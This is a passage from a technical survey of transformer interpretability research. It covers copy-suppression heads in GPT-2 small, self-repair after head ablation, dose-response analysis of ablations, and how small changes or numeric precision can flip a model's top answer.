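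The head pushes down a word only if earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. The prediction makes the head's query match the word's key, and the earlier occurrence gives the head a position to read the word from.

The same steps explain why head 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct answer, "Mary", in the IOI task. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 copy "Mary" to the last position, and head 10.7 then reads the copied name and lowers its logit. When McDougall and colleagues broke down the difference between head 10.7's attention scores for "Mary" and "John", the ten largest terms all involved a query from one of these two name movers.

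To test whether the account fits ordinary text, the researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head mattered most. In 80% of the sample, the model's ten leading predictions before the head acted included a word from the text, the head attended to that word more than to almost any other, and the word's logit was among the ten that the head lowered most.

### Evidence from the weights

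McDougall and colleagues tested the third step using the head's matrices. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed how head 10.7 would change every logit if it put all its attention on that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", which there is little reason to copy.

The head behaved similarly on real text. In 78.2% of the cases where it gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. It sometimes suppressed a related form even more, such as "prison" when it attended to "prisons".

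For the second step, the researchers used a token's output direction as the input to the query, to imitate a stream that strongly predicts that token. They then compared the query with every token's key. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the token's own key scored highest.

GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output, so this result could arise simply because the head attends to repetitions of the current word. But the match was much weaker when the researchers built the query from the vector of a word the model had just read, so the head responds mainly to the predicted word. The match doesn't fully explain the head's behavior, because the researchers preserved less of its effect when they kept only the part of the real queries that lay along output directions.

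### What the 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's impact. To obtain this figure, they deleted everything else the head does, using two filters on the vectors that it writes from each position:

- The attention filter keeps the vectors from the 5% of earlier positions whose tokens the model predicts most strongly at that point. It replaces the rest with averages.
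- The output filter keeps only the part of each vector that lies along the output direction of the token at that position, and only if this part lowers the token's logit.

They compared the model's predictions with and without this change using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let $D_{\text{filtered}}$ be the average divergence from the original predictions when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ the divergence when an average replaces the head's whole direct effect. The share explained is

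$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{filtered}}}{D_{\text{mean}}} = 0.769$$

If removing the head's direct effect moves the predictions by 100 units, keeping only copy suppression moves them by 23.1. The attention filter alone preserves 95.2% of the effect, and the output filter alone preserves 81.1%. In the 1% of cases where the head matters most, both filters together preserve 88.1%.

The 76.9% figure depends on the measure used, and it isn't how often the head suppresses copying. The filtered head reproduces 82% of the original head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases in loss can't cancel. The filters also preserve more than half the effect of many other late heads, although head 10.7 has the highest score. The case for copy suppression therefore depends as much on the head's weights as on this percentage. McDougall and colleagues don't establish when the head acts or how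 strongly.

### Why lowering a likely answer can reduce the loss

The training loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the model gives a token probability $p$, the token is correct in a fraction $q$ of such cases, and a head lowers its logit by $\delta$. The average loss then changes by

$$q\,\delta + \log\!\big(1 - p + p\,e^{-\delta}\big)$$

The first term is the extra loss when the token is correct. The second term is negative, because lowering one logit leaves a larger share of the probability for the other tokens. For a small $\delta$, the sum is about $\delta(q-p)$, so a little suppression helps if the model is overconfident ($p > q$) and hurts if it isn't. For example, suppose the model gives "love" a probability of 60%. Lowering its logit by 1 reduces the loss by 0.08 if "love" is correct 40% of the time, but increases it by 0.12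 if "love" is correct 60% of the time.

Head 10.7's effects fit this explanation. It makes the model's predictions less concentrated and reduces a measure of overconfidence, while most other heads do the reverse. Removing its direct effect raised the average loss by 0.0102, from a little over 3. The head therefore lowers the loss on average, but it raises the loss on almost as many predictions as it lowers it.

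McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a by-product, and that the head may have formed to correct earlier heads that copy words too readily. They suggest checking whether suppression appears alongside copying during training.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) traced copying and suppression through saved training checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three models preferred the repeated name, "John", for a time. At its lowest point, the smallest model was right in 31.7% of cases. Some heads were already copying "John" to the output, but the head that would later suppress it most gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention. By the end of training, that head gave the second "John" 93% of its attention and strongly lowered John's logit.

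Dahiya and Blondin then put this head's fully trained matrices into the early model and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85. Across the three models, the same transplant closed 35 to 68% of the gap between the early and final logit differences.

Copying comes first, which fits the idea that suppression develops to correct it, although the experiment doesn't establish the reason for this order. Unlike the negative name movers, these heads lower the wrong name. The researchers chose them for their effect on the answer, not for responding to predicted words, so they might not perform copy suppression in the strict sense.

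### Supporting a rival and anti-induction

Lowering Mary's logit raises John relative to Mary, but it raises every other word relative to Mary by the same amount. A head that increases John's logit also raises John relative to the other words.

Suppression also rarely changes the model's answer on the IOI task. Removing head 10.7 widens Mary's lead, so the head's direct effect could change the answer only on the few prompts where "John" wins.

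Anti-induction is more closely related to copy suppression. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If the text contains A followed by B, and later A again, these heads attend to B and raise its logit. Anti-induction heads lower B's logit instead.

Copy suppression would produce this behaviour without a separate mechanism. The induction heads predict B, which is already in the text, and a later head reads it and lowers its logit. To test the connection, McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on repeated sequences of random tokens and on IOI prompts. Among heads that lowered the copied token in both tests, the two scores correlated strongly, and head 10.7 had the highest scores in GPT-2 small. Since random sequences contain no sentences about Mary and John, these heads can't depend on the details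 of the IOI task. However, the researchers also found heads that showed only one of the two behaviours.

### False statements or any copied answer

After the false statement "iPhone was developed by Google", heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small help the true answer by lowering the logit of "Google". The heads might oppose statements that conflict with stored facts, or they might suppress whatever the model is about to copy. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this by reconciling the work of three groups, led by Ortu, Yu and McDougall. They mainly reran and extended the experiments of Ortu and colleagues. Like that group, they strengthened the two GPT-2 small heads and three heads in Pythia 6.9B by multiplying the heads' attention to the stated answer.

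Their most informative test replaced the false statement with a true one, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads steadily lowered the share of correct answers, though it should have had little effect if they opposed only false statements. With attention multiplied by ten, the share dropped below 70% in both models, and Pythia mostly produced "the" or "also" when it didn't give the correct answer. The heads therefore suppress true statements as well, at least when strengthened. The weights of head 10.7 suggest that it also does this at normal strength.

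Suppressing the stated answer doesn't guarantee that the model recalls the fact. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject already contained the true answer, as "Microsoft Office" contains "Microsoft". With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these cases. In the others, it gave the true answer only 23% of the time, and 45% of its answers were neither the true nor the false one. Some apparent factual recall may therefore be copying from the subject. Pythia depended less on such hints. Without them, strengthening the heads raised its share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

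The effect also depends on the wording. Replacing the opening word "Redefine" with phrases such as "This is true" didn't change which answer the main GPT-2 heads favoured, but rewriting one or both sentences in the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by" changed the result considerably. The table shows the percentage of true answers GPT-2 small gave after a false statement.

| Form of the statement | Form of the final sentence | Unmodified | Attention × 5 | Attention × 10 |
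|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 4.1 | 50.3 | 52.7 |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 0.5 | 29.0 | 44.8 |
| Normal | "Consider" | 6.0 | 61.8 | 39.2 |
| "Consider" | Normal | 21.9 | 76.5 | 54.3 |

The true answer wins more often when the two sentences have different forms. Campregher and colleagues suggest that matching forms strengthen the tendency to copy, so overcoming it takes more suppression. Strengthening the suppression too much breaks the model. In each of the four cases, fewer than 1% of answers were true at a factor of 100.

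### Differences between subjects

The heads may suppress true and false statements alike, but the strength of suppression depends on the topic. Campregher and colleagues sorted the prompts by the type of subject and answer, such as a place, a language or an organisation. In GPT-2 small, the strength of the main heads varied much more with the type of answer than with the type of subject. Each head still favoured the same side in every category.

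In Pythia 6.9B, several heads that strongly affected some categories had almost no effect on others. Heads 18.10 and 24.5 favoured the false answer in some categories and the true answer in others. Their average effects over the whole dataset were close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed them.

The researchers also examined which words the heads' value-output circuits encode. For head 20.18, the strongest suppressor in Pythia, these were mostly places and languages, the categories where it had the most effect. They conclude that heads may specialise more as models grow. But they compared only two models, and these came from different families, so something other than size could explain the difference in specialisation.

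### Weaker suppression in larger models

McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but their direct effects were much smaller than those in GPT-2 small. Unlike the heads in GPT-2 small, the Llama heads did not divide into groups for and against the correct name on IOI prompts. The researchers suspected that larger models spread the same behaviour over more heads.

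In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison, using six Pythia models trained on the same data. They tested the heads' weights for the two properties that McDougall and colleagues had found in head 10.7, and measured the effect of the two best-matching heads in each model. In the 410-million-parameter model, these heads reduced the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, or 25% of the final logit difference. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they reduced it by 0.2 logits, or 5%. The figure for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, was 9%.

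Smaller models may need more suppression because their middle layers overshoot the final logit difference. Gupta and colleagues applied the final normalisation and output directions to the residual stream after each layer to estimate the logit difference at that point. The estimate rose above its final value and then fell in the four smaller models, but was highest at the end in the two largest. Suppression and overshoot also tended to develop together during training.

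This evidence is correlational, and the overshoot depends on what the correct name is compared with. When the researchers compared it with the average of all other tokens instead of with the repeated name, the estimate peaked at the last layer in every model. Because they measured only two heads per model, they would also have missed any suppression spread across many heads in a larger model.

### Suppression on instruction

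Copy suppression happens without any instruction, but a prompt can also explicitly forbid a word. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how the Llama 2 chat models respond when the forbidden word is the correct answer. For example, they asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in and forbade either "California" or a wrong answer such as "Florida". On average, forbidding the correct answer reduced its odds more than 1,000-fold compared with forbidding a wrong one.

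The researchers divided the final stream of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 parts: the starting vector and the outputs of 1,024 heads and 32 feed-forward layers. They then copied each part's output from the run that forbade the correct answer into the run that forbade a wrong one, and ranked the parts by how much this lowered the correct answer's odds. Copying the top 35 together, 28 heads and 7 feed-forward layers, had as much effect as copying all 1,057. The models with 13 and 70 billion parameters needed 36 and 34 parts. Other parts also suppress the correct answer, since copying more of them increased the suppression until the last ones in the ranking reversed the excess.

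The 35 parts varied widely. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the other heads, and generally lowered the logits of the tokens they attended to. But the top-ranked head, 18.9, gave the forbidden word 57% of its attention, while the twelfth-ranked head, 31.27, gave it only 0.04%. Head 19.13 was not among the 35, although it attended to the forbidden word more than head 31.27 did and had a more suppressive value-output circuit.

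This overlaps somewhat with copy suppression, because the important heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was also the correct answer. But while the query of GPT-2's head 10.7 matches one particular word, head 18.9 seems to respond to whichever word the prompt forbids. Its attention hardly changed when the researchers paired its query from one prompt with the key of a different forbidden word from another. The researchers could not fully explain the attention of any of the suppressing heads.

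*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) compared how much Llama 3.1 8B attends to a concept's words when a prompt forbids the concept and when it simply mentions it. Average attention was slightly lower when the prompt forbade the concept, but some middle-layer heads attended to the words more, by up to 6.8 percentage points. These attention measurements don't show that the heads lower any logits.

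Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured contributions to the logit of a word that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had been told not to use. The model used the word in 5% of samples when it was unlikely to do so even without the instruction, and in 44% when the word's probability without the instruction was at least 80%. The table shows what the last layer added to the word's logit for the second group of prompts.

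| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the word | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| Used the word | −0.8 | +12.4 |

Attention pushed against the forbidden word whether the model avoided it or not, though slightly harder in the successes. The feed-forward layer differed much more between the two outcomes. Replacing any one layer's attention output at the last position with its value from a run without the instruction changed the word's probability by at most 10 percentage points, so no single attention layer accounts for the suppression. In 27% of the failures, the instruction made the forbidden word more likely.

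## What happens when a competing head is removed

Removing a head is a poor way to measure its part in a choice, because later components can change their outputs in response. The fall in the logit difference then combines the head's lost contribution with those changes. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured both in GPT-2 small. When they zeroed the three name movers, which had contributed 2.52 logits to Mary's lead over John, the lead fell by only 0.28. The table shows what made up the difference, in rounded figures.

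| Source of Mary's lead | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backup name movers copy "Mary" weakly in the intact model and more strongly once the name movers are removed. They accounted for about half of the recovery. The rest came from the remaining heads, which include the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. Self-repair includes both heads supporting the answer more and heads opposing it less.

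### Early findings

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers in 2022, when they disabled the name movers and measured the other heads again. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might encourage it to develop spares. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, which ruled out dropout as a general explanation.

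"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" describes an experiment on 1,209 factual prompts in which the output of one whole attention layer at the last position was replaced with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then supported the answer more strongly, as layer 20 did in one example when layer 18 was replaced. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together offset about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

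Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of layers and used ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. On average, repair followed the removal of many late heads in several model families, but its size varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's whole contribution. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clear explanation was unlikely and identified two partial causes.

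Removing a head also changes the scale of the final normalisation, which can partly make up for the loss. A head that supports the leading token usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The normalisation then divides by a smaller scale, which enlarges everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, zeroing a head in the last attention layer sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had supported it. The normalisation must have caused this, because no later component could respond to the change.

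The other cause is a small number of neurons in feed-forward layers that normally cancel part of what the head writes. In Llama 7B, one neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of a head's effect, but different prompts involved different neurons.

### Three kinds of later component

Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.3. Some later component must have changed its contribution by +0.7, which could happen in different ways. The table shows what three invented components contribute as we weaken the head.

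| Later component | Head at full strength | Head at half strength | Head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | −0.70 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Graded backup | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Switched backup | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The opponent always subtracts 70% of what the head writes, so it has nothing to subtract once the head is gone. The graded backup replaces 70% of whatever output the head loses. The switched backup does nothing until the head is weak enough. McGrath and colleagues described the opponent and the switched backup in a similar toy model, and called them erasure and self-repair.

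Removing the head completely gives the same change of +0.7 in all three cases, so we have to weaken it gradually to recognise a switch. Distinguishing an opponent from a graded backup also requires knowing what the component contributes in the intact model.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of a signal in this way. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, replacing the activations of one or two feed-forward neurons with those from the partner statement reduced the right answer's lead by 53 to 57%. The researchers call these neurons the core.

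Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Forcing the neuron to a value $v$ then corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

In an invented example, a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. A dose of 1 leaves these activations unchanged. At 0, the neuron has the same activation on both statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. At −1, the activations are swapped, giving 2 on the true statement and 6 on the false one.

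| Value forced on the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation does not remove the signal here. It more than reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for pairs with similar activations. For example, if the mean is 4 and a pair has activations of 5 and 4.8, the dose on the statement with 5 is −9. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which other prompt supplies the replacement value.

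At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what a later unit $r$ contributed to the right answer's lead. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose there, and recorded how far the lead fell. Within the normal range, from −1 to 1, this contribution roughly follows a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how much the core's signal changes that contribution. A unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because its support for the right answer grows as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive $\gamma_r$ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

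One neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model has an $\text{own}_r$ of −0.39 and a $\gamma_r$ of −0.40. It lowers the right answer's lead by 0.79 logits in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core's signal is removed (a dose of 0). The difference of 0.40 looks like a repair, but the neuron still lowers the right answer's lead.

### How well the line fits

The researchers chose later units whose output directions promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". The core could reach 81 of these units, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The test considered only the slope, so it doesn't show how many of the 68 units respond linearly to the core.

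To test whether the responses were linear, the researchers fitted a line for each unit at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at ½ and −½, which they had held back from the fit. The typical error was 9% or less of a unit's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Joining neighbouring measurements instead of fitting one line to the whole range predicted the held-back points even better, so the true responses bend slightly. Most of these units still responded smoothly, without the step that a switch would have produced.

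Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off, and only 10 of the 68 units stayed close to their lines. The formula therefore can't predict the effect of a zero ablation that corresponds to a dose of −2 or −9.

The coupling also seems to be present before any intervention. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the direction that the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

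Most of the 81 units are feed-forward neurons, and the others include single directions within a head's output, but none is a whole attention head. The evidence for whole heads comes from GPT-2 small. The researchers used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names between paired prompts. The swap could affect ten heads of the known circuit in layers 10 and 11. Seven of them followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

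| Head | Role | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |

Two more backups, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response, apparently because the head depends on the name movers largely through head 10.7. When the researchers made 10.7 part of the core, 11.10's response became linear and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27.

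This test covers only ten heads in one model, and its results are somewhat fragile. Without the measurements from the intact model, two of the heads no longer passed, and a head in layer 8 passed even though the swap cannot affect it.

### Finding backups by their growth

The dose experiments start from later units that the researchers have already chosen. Gong and colleagues wanted to find backups without choosing candidates in advance. Removing heads one at a time works badly, because a backup may matter little while the main heads are working. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures how much removing a head changes the model's output, first in the intact model and then with the name movers already removed. A head's score is the increase from the first measurement to the second.

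The method was tested on the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not name movers, eight of which are known backups. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking would average 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.67 |
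| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.76 |
| Growth in the effect | 0.94 |

The effect after removal is less informative by itself because it is also large for heads that already mattered before the removal. Even with an AUC of 0.94, only four of the top eight heads were known backups. The other four may not be errors, since the list of known backups may be incomplete. For example, it omits head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues count as a backup and which a separate search by Gong and colleagues also singled out.

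The result depends on which heads the researchers remove first. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth and in the size of their effect on the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

To test whether the backups cause the recovery, the researchers removed the name movers and held other heads at their normal outputs so they could not respond. Holding the eight known backups reduced Mary's lead by a further 0.57 logits, and holding the method's top eight reduced it by 0.90. Holding eight random heads reduced it by 0.27, with wide variation. The known backups had increased their direct contributions by 1.11, about twice the loss from holding them. Other components probably made up part of the difference when the backups were held.

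The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. On tasks with repeated text, the extra heads the method chose completed a circuit better than random heads did in all eight other models tested. They beat a simpler choice, the model's next-strongest induction heads, in only five.

### Splitting repair into three parts

Gupta and colleagues asked how much each kind of response contributes. They zeroed retrieval heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit, and divided the effect on the lead exactly:

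$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the removed heads' direct contribution, and $H$ is the fall in the lead. The repair is the difference between $D$ and $H$. It consists of the suppression that copy suppression heads no longer apply ($R$), the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers ($B$), and the effect of the final normalisation ($N$).

Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to a repair of 0.97 logits. Released suppression supplied 0.32 of this, the backup response 0.51, and normalisation 0.14. The next table gives the same split, in rounded logits, for six Pythia models after roughly equal damage.

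| Model | Lost contribution | Released suppression | Backup response | Normalisation | Fall in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models repaired slightly more than all the damage, while the three larger ones repaired only about a third to a half of it. This is partly because the larger models apply less suppression to begin with, so they have less suppression to release.

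The small net backup response in the largest model hides larger effects. When the researchers held the main responding heads at their normal outputs, as in the test on GPT-2 small, the fall in the 12-billion-parameter model increased from 0.58 to 0.88, although the net response of all its remaining heads (the attention part of $B$) was only 0.07. The response in this model involved 34 heads, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads' changes may cancel others'.

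In the 1-billion-parameter model, blocking the single backup head changed the lead by only 0.10 logits, while blocking it together with the copy suppression heads changed the lead by 1.04. With both blocked, the lead fell by 0.82, slightly more than the lost contribution of 0.80, so there was no net repair. The two kinds of response can apparently replace each other. While the backup head restores the copied name, the copy suppression heads still have that name to suppress. When the backup head is blocked, they can suppress less instead.

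Repair is not just a reaction to the artificial step of zeroing a head. When the researchers stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, as companies do to make models cheaper to run, the heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution. The lead fell by only 0.54. (They deliberately chose a crude way of rounding the weights.)

### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is the release of opposition that already exists in the intact model, while Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active. But Gong and colleagues' own measurements show a gradual change rather than a switch. When they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average loss from also removing a backup rose by nearly the same amount at each step, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

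The backups were already helping in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57 logits to Mary's lead, so they are not opponents either. A negative $\gamma$ means that a head's support for the answer grows as the name movers weaken, which can happen even if the head never opposed the answer. Among the three invented components, head 10.7 resembles the opponent, and the backup name movers resemble the graded backup. Both are counterweights by Ahmad and colleagues' definition, whereas Gupta and colleagues count head 10.7 as released suppression and the backup name movers as backup response.

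Much of the disagreement is therefore about terminology, but the dose account may also miss part of what the backups do. In its GPT-2 test, the slopes of the seven backups add up to only about 0.3 logits between the normal dose and a dose of 0. After zero ablation, the eight known backups increased their direct contributions by 1.11. The first figure includes effects through later heads and the second doesn't, but the interventions also differ. Swapping "Mary" and "John" changes which name the name movers copy, while the residual stream still indicates that they copied a name. Zeroing the name movers removes that information too. If the backups respond mainly to whether any name has been copied, changing the dose would hardly affect them.

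Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text. On the IOI task, these heads began copying when they received the residual stream from before the name movers had acted. Rushing and Nanda hypothesize that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it also signals that it is done. They note that induction heads and S-Inhibition heads don't seem to fit this hypothesis.

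In the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected later heads. The copy suppression heads suppressed less, as they do when the retrieval heads are removed entirely. The backup heads hardly changed, so they seem to respond to wider changes in the residual stream rather than directly to the missing output.

The estimates for normalisation also differ, but the studies used different interventions and measures. Rushing and Nanda put its share at about 30% of a head's direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with an unrelated one, which tends to shorten the residual stream vector. Ahmad and colleagues swapped a signal for its opposite, which need not shorten it. Rushing and Nanda also measured the logit of one token, which rescaling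 affects more than it affects the difference between two close candidates.

### Reading a single-head ablation

By the earlier definition, heads compete only if changing one head's contribution changes which candidate is ahead. A head can fail this test because later components compensate for its removal. In the three smaller Pythia models, removing heads that supported the correct name slightly increased that name's lead, so a ranking by ablation alone would count those heads as opponents.

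Repair also makes it harder to measure the heads that lower an answer's score. Head 11.10 responds more to the name movers when 10.7 is held fixed, so the effect of removing either head depends on whether the other can still react.

Ablation effects are also hard to compare between heads, because the same procedure can disturb some heads more than others. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation fell outside the normal range on 8% of prompt pairs for head 9.9 and on 40% for head 9.6. A difference between their ablation effects could partly reflect how strongly each head was disturbed. Comparisons between models are no more reliable, since the same loss of direct contribution lowered the lead in the largest Pythia model but not in the smallest.

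A more informative report would give the head's direct contribution, the fall in the logit difference when later components can respond to the ablation, and the fall when the experimenters hold those components at their normal outputs. The difference between the two falls is the size of the repair. Rushing and Nanda also recommend either freezing the normalisation during the test or avoiding zero ablation. They expect single ablations to remain useful for finding the most important heads, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that partial repair seldom hides them. Heads near the cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified.

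## When a small change flips the answer

When persuasion succeeds, a decision head's output jumps from one option's corner to another, but most units in the dose experiments responded almost linearly. These findings are compatible because an answer can change abruptly even if every component changes smoothly. Researchers use words such as "threshold" and "tipping point" for at least four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

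| What happens | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|
| The top answer changes because a smooth logit difference crosses zero | The logit difference changes steadily, with nothing unusual at the point where the answer changes |
| The softmax turns a modest score gap into a large shift of attention | The scores change gradually while the weights shift a lot |
| A component stays at rest until its input passes some level | The output stays flat as the input rises in small steps, then bends |
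| A behaviour appears suddenly in training | Networks trained on slightly different amounts of data, or saved at nearby steps, behave very differently |

### Two heads in balance

Suppose one head puts a weight of $w$ on candidate X and $1-w$ on candidate Y. With all its attention on one candidate, it would push the logit difference by 4 in that candidate's favour, so it contributes $4w - 4(1-w)$, or $4(2w-1)$. A second head always adds −2, which favours Y. Together they give

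$$D = 4(2w-1) - 2 = 8w - 6$$

X is ahead only if $w$ exceeds 0.75. At $w = 0.75$, X has three times Y's weight, which requires a score gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The table assumes that X and Y are the only possible answers.

| Score gap in X's favour | Weight on X | Logit difference | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −2.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.83 | 0.30 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
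| 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.62 | 0.83 |

Moving the gap from 1.05 to 1.15 raises X's probability only from 0.48 to 0.52, but under greedy decoding, which always outputs the top token, it changes the answer from Y to X every time. If the model sampled from its probabilities instead, a user would hardly notice the change. Neither head does anything unusual at a gap of 1.10, where the answer flips, and the logit difference is rising more slowly there than at a gap of 0.

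For a head of strength $a$ against a fixed opposition $b$, X wins if $a(2w-1) > b$, which gives the threshold

$$w > \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right), \qquad \text{or a score gap above } \ln\frac{a+b}{a-b}$$

If $b$ is at least $a$, the required weight is 1 or more, but a softmax always leaves Y some weight, so no shift of attention can flip the answer. With an opposition of 5, for example, X would still be 1 logit behind even if the first head put all its weight on X. The required gap also grows quickly as $b$ approaches $a$, reaching 4.4 at $b = 3.9$.

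An attention sink makes a flip harder. If the head gives half its attention to a token from which it writes nothing, its strength falls from 4 to 2. X then can't overcome the opposition of 2, however the head divides the other half.

The answer can also flip while the head's preference stays the same. If a query vector three times as long raises X's lead in score from 0.5 to 1.5, X's weight grows from 62% to 82%, and X wins. Comparing the scores with the weights shows how much the softmax contributes. To move X from 10% to 90% of the weight, the score gap must go from −2.2 to 2.2. If the gap jumps by that much after a tiny change to the prompt, the cause is in the queries or keys, not the softmax.

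The example treats the opposition as fixed, but some heads' opposition changes with the contribution they oppose. If the second head always subtracted half of whatever the first contributed, the total would be $2(2w-1)$. X would then win whenever $w$ exceeded 0.5, as it would without the second head. This kind of opposition shrinks the winner's lead without changing the winner, so its size at one setting isn't enough to predict a flip.

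### Near ties and rounding errors

Rounding errors can be enough to flip an answer. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. Across six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different outputs in the two formats.

If the top token leads a rival by $\Delta$, and the new format changes their logits by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the rival overtakes it when

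$$\delta_2 - \delta_1 > \Delta$$

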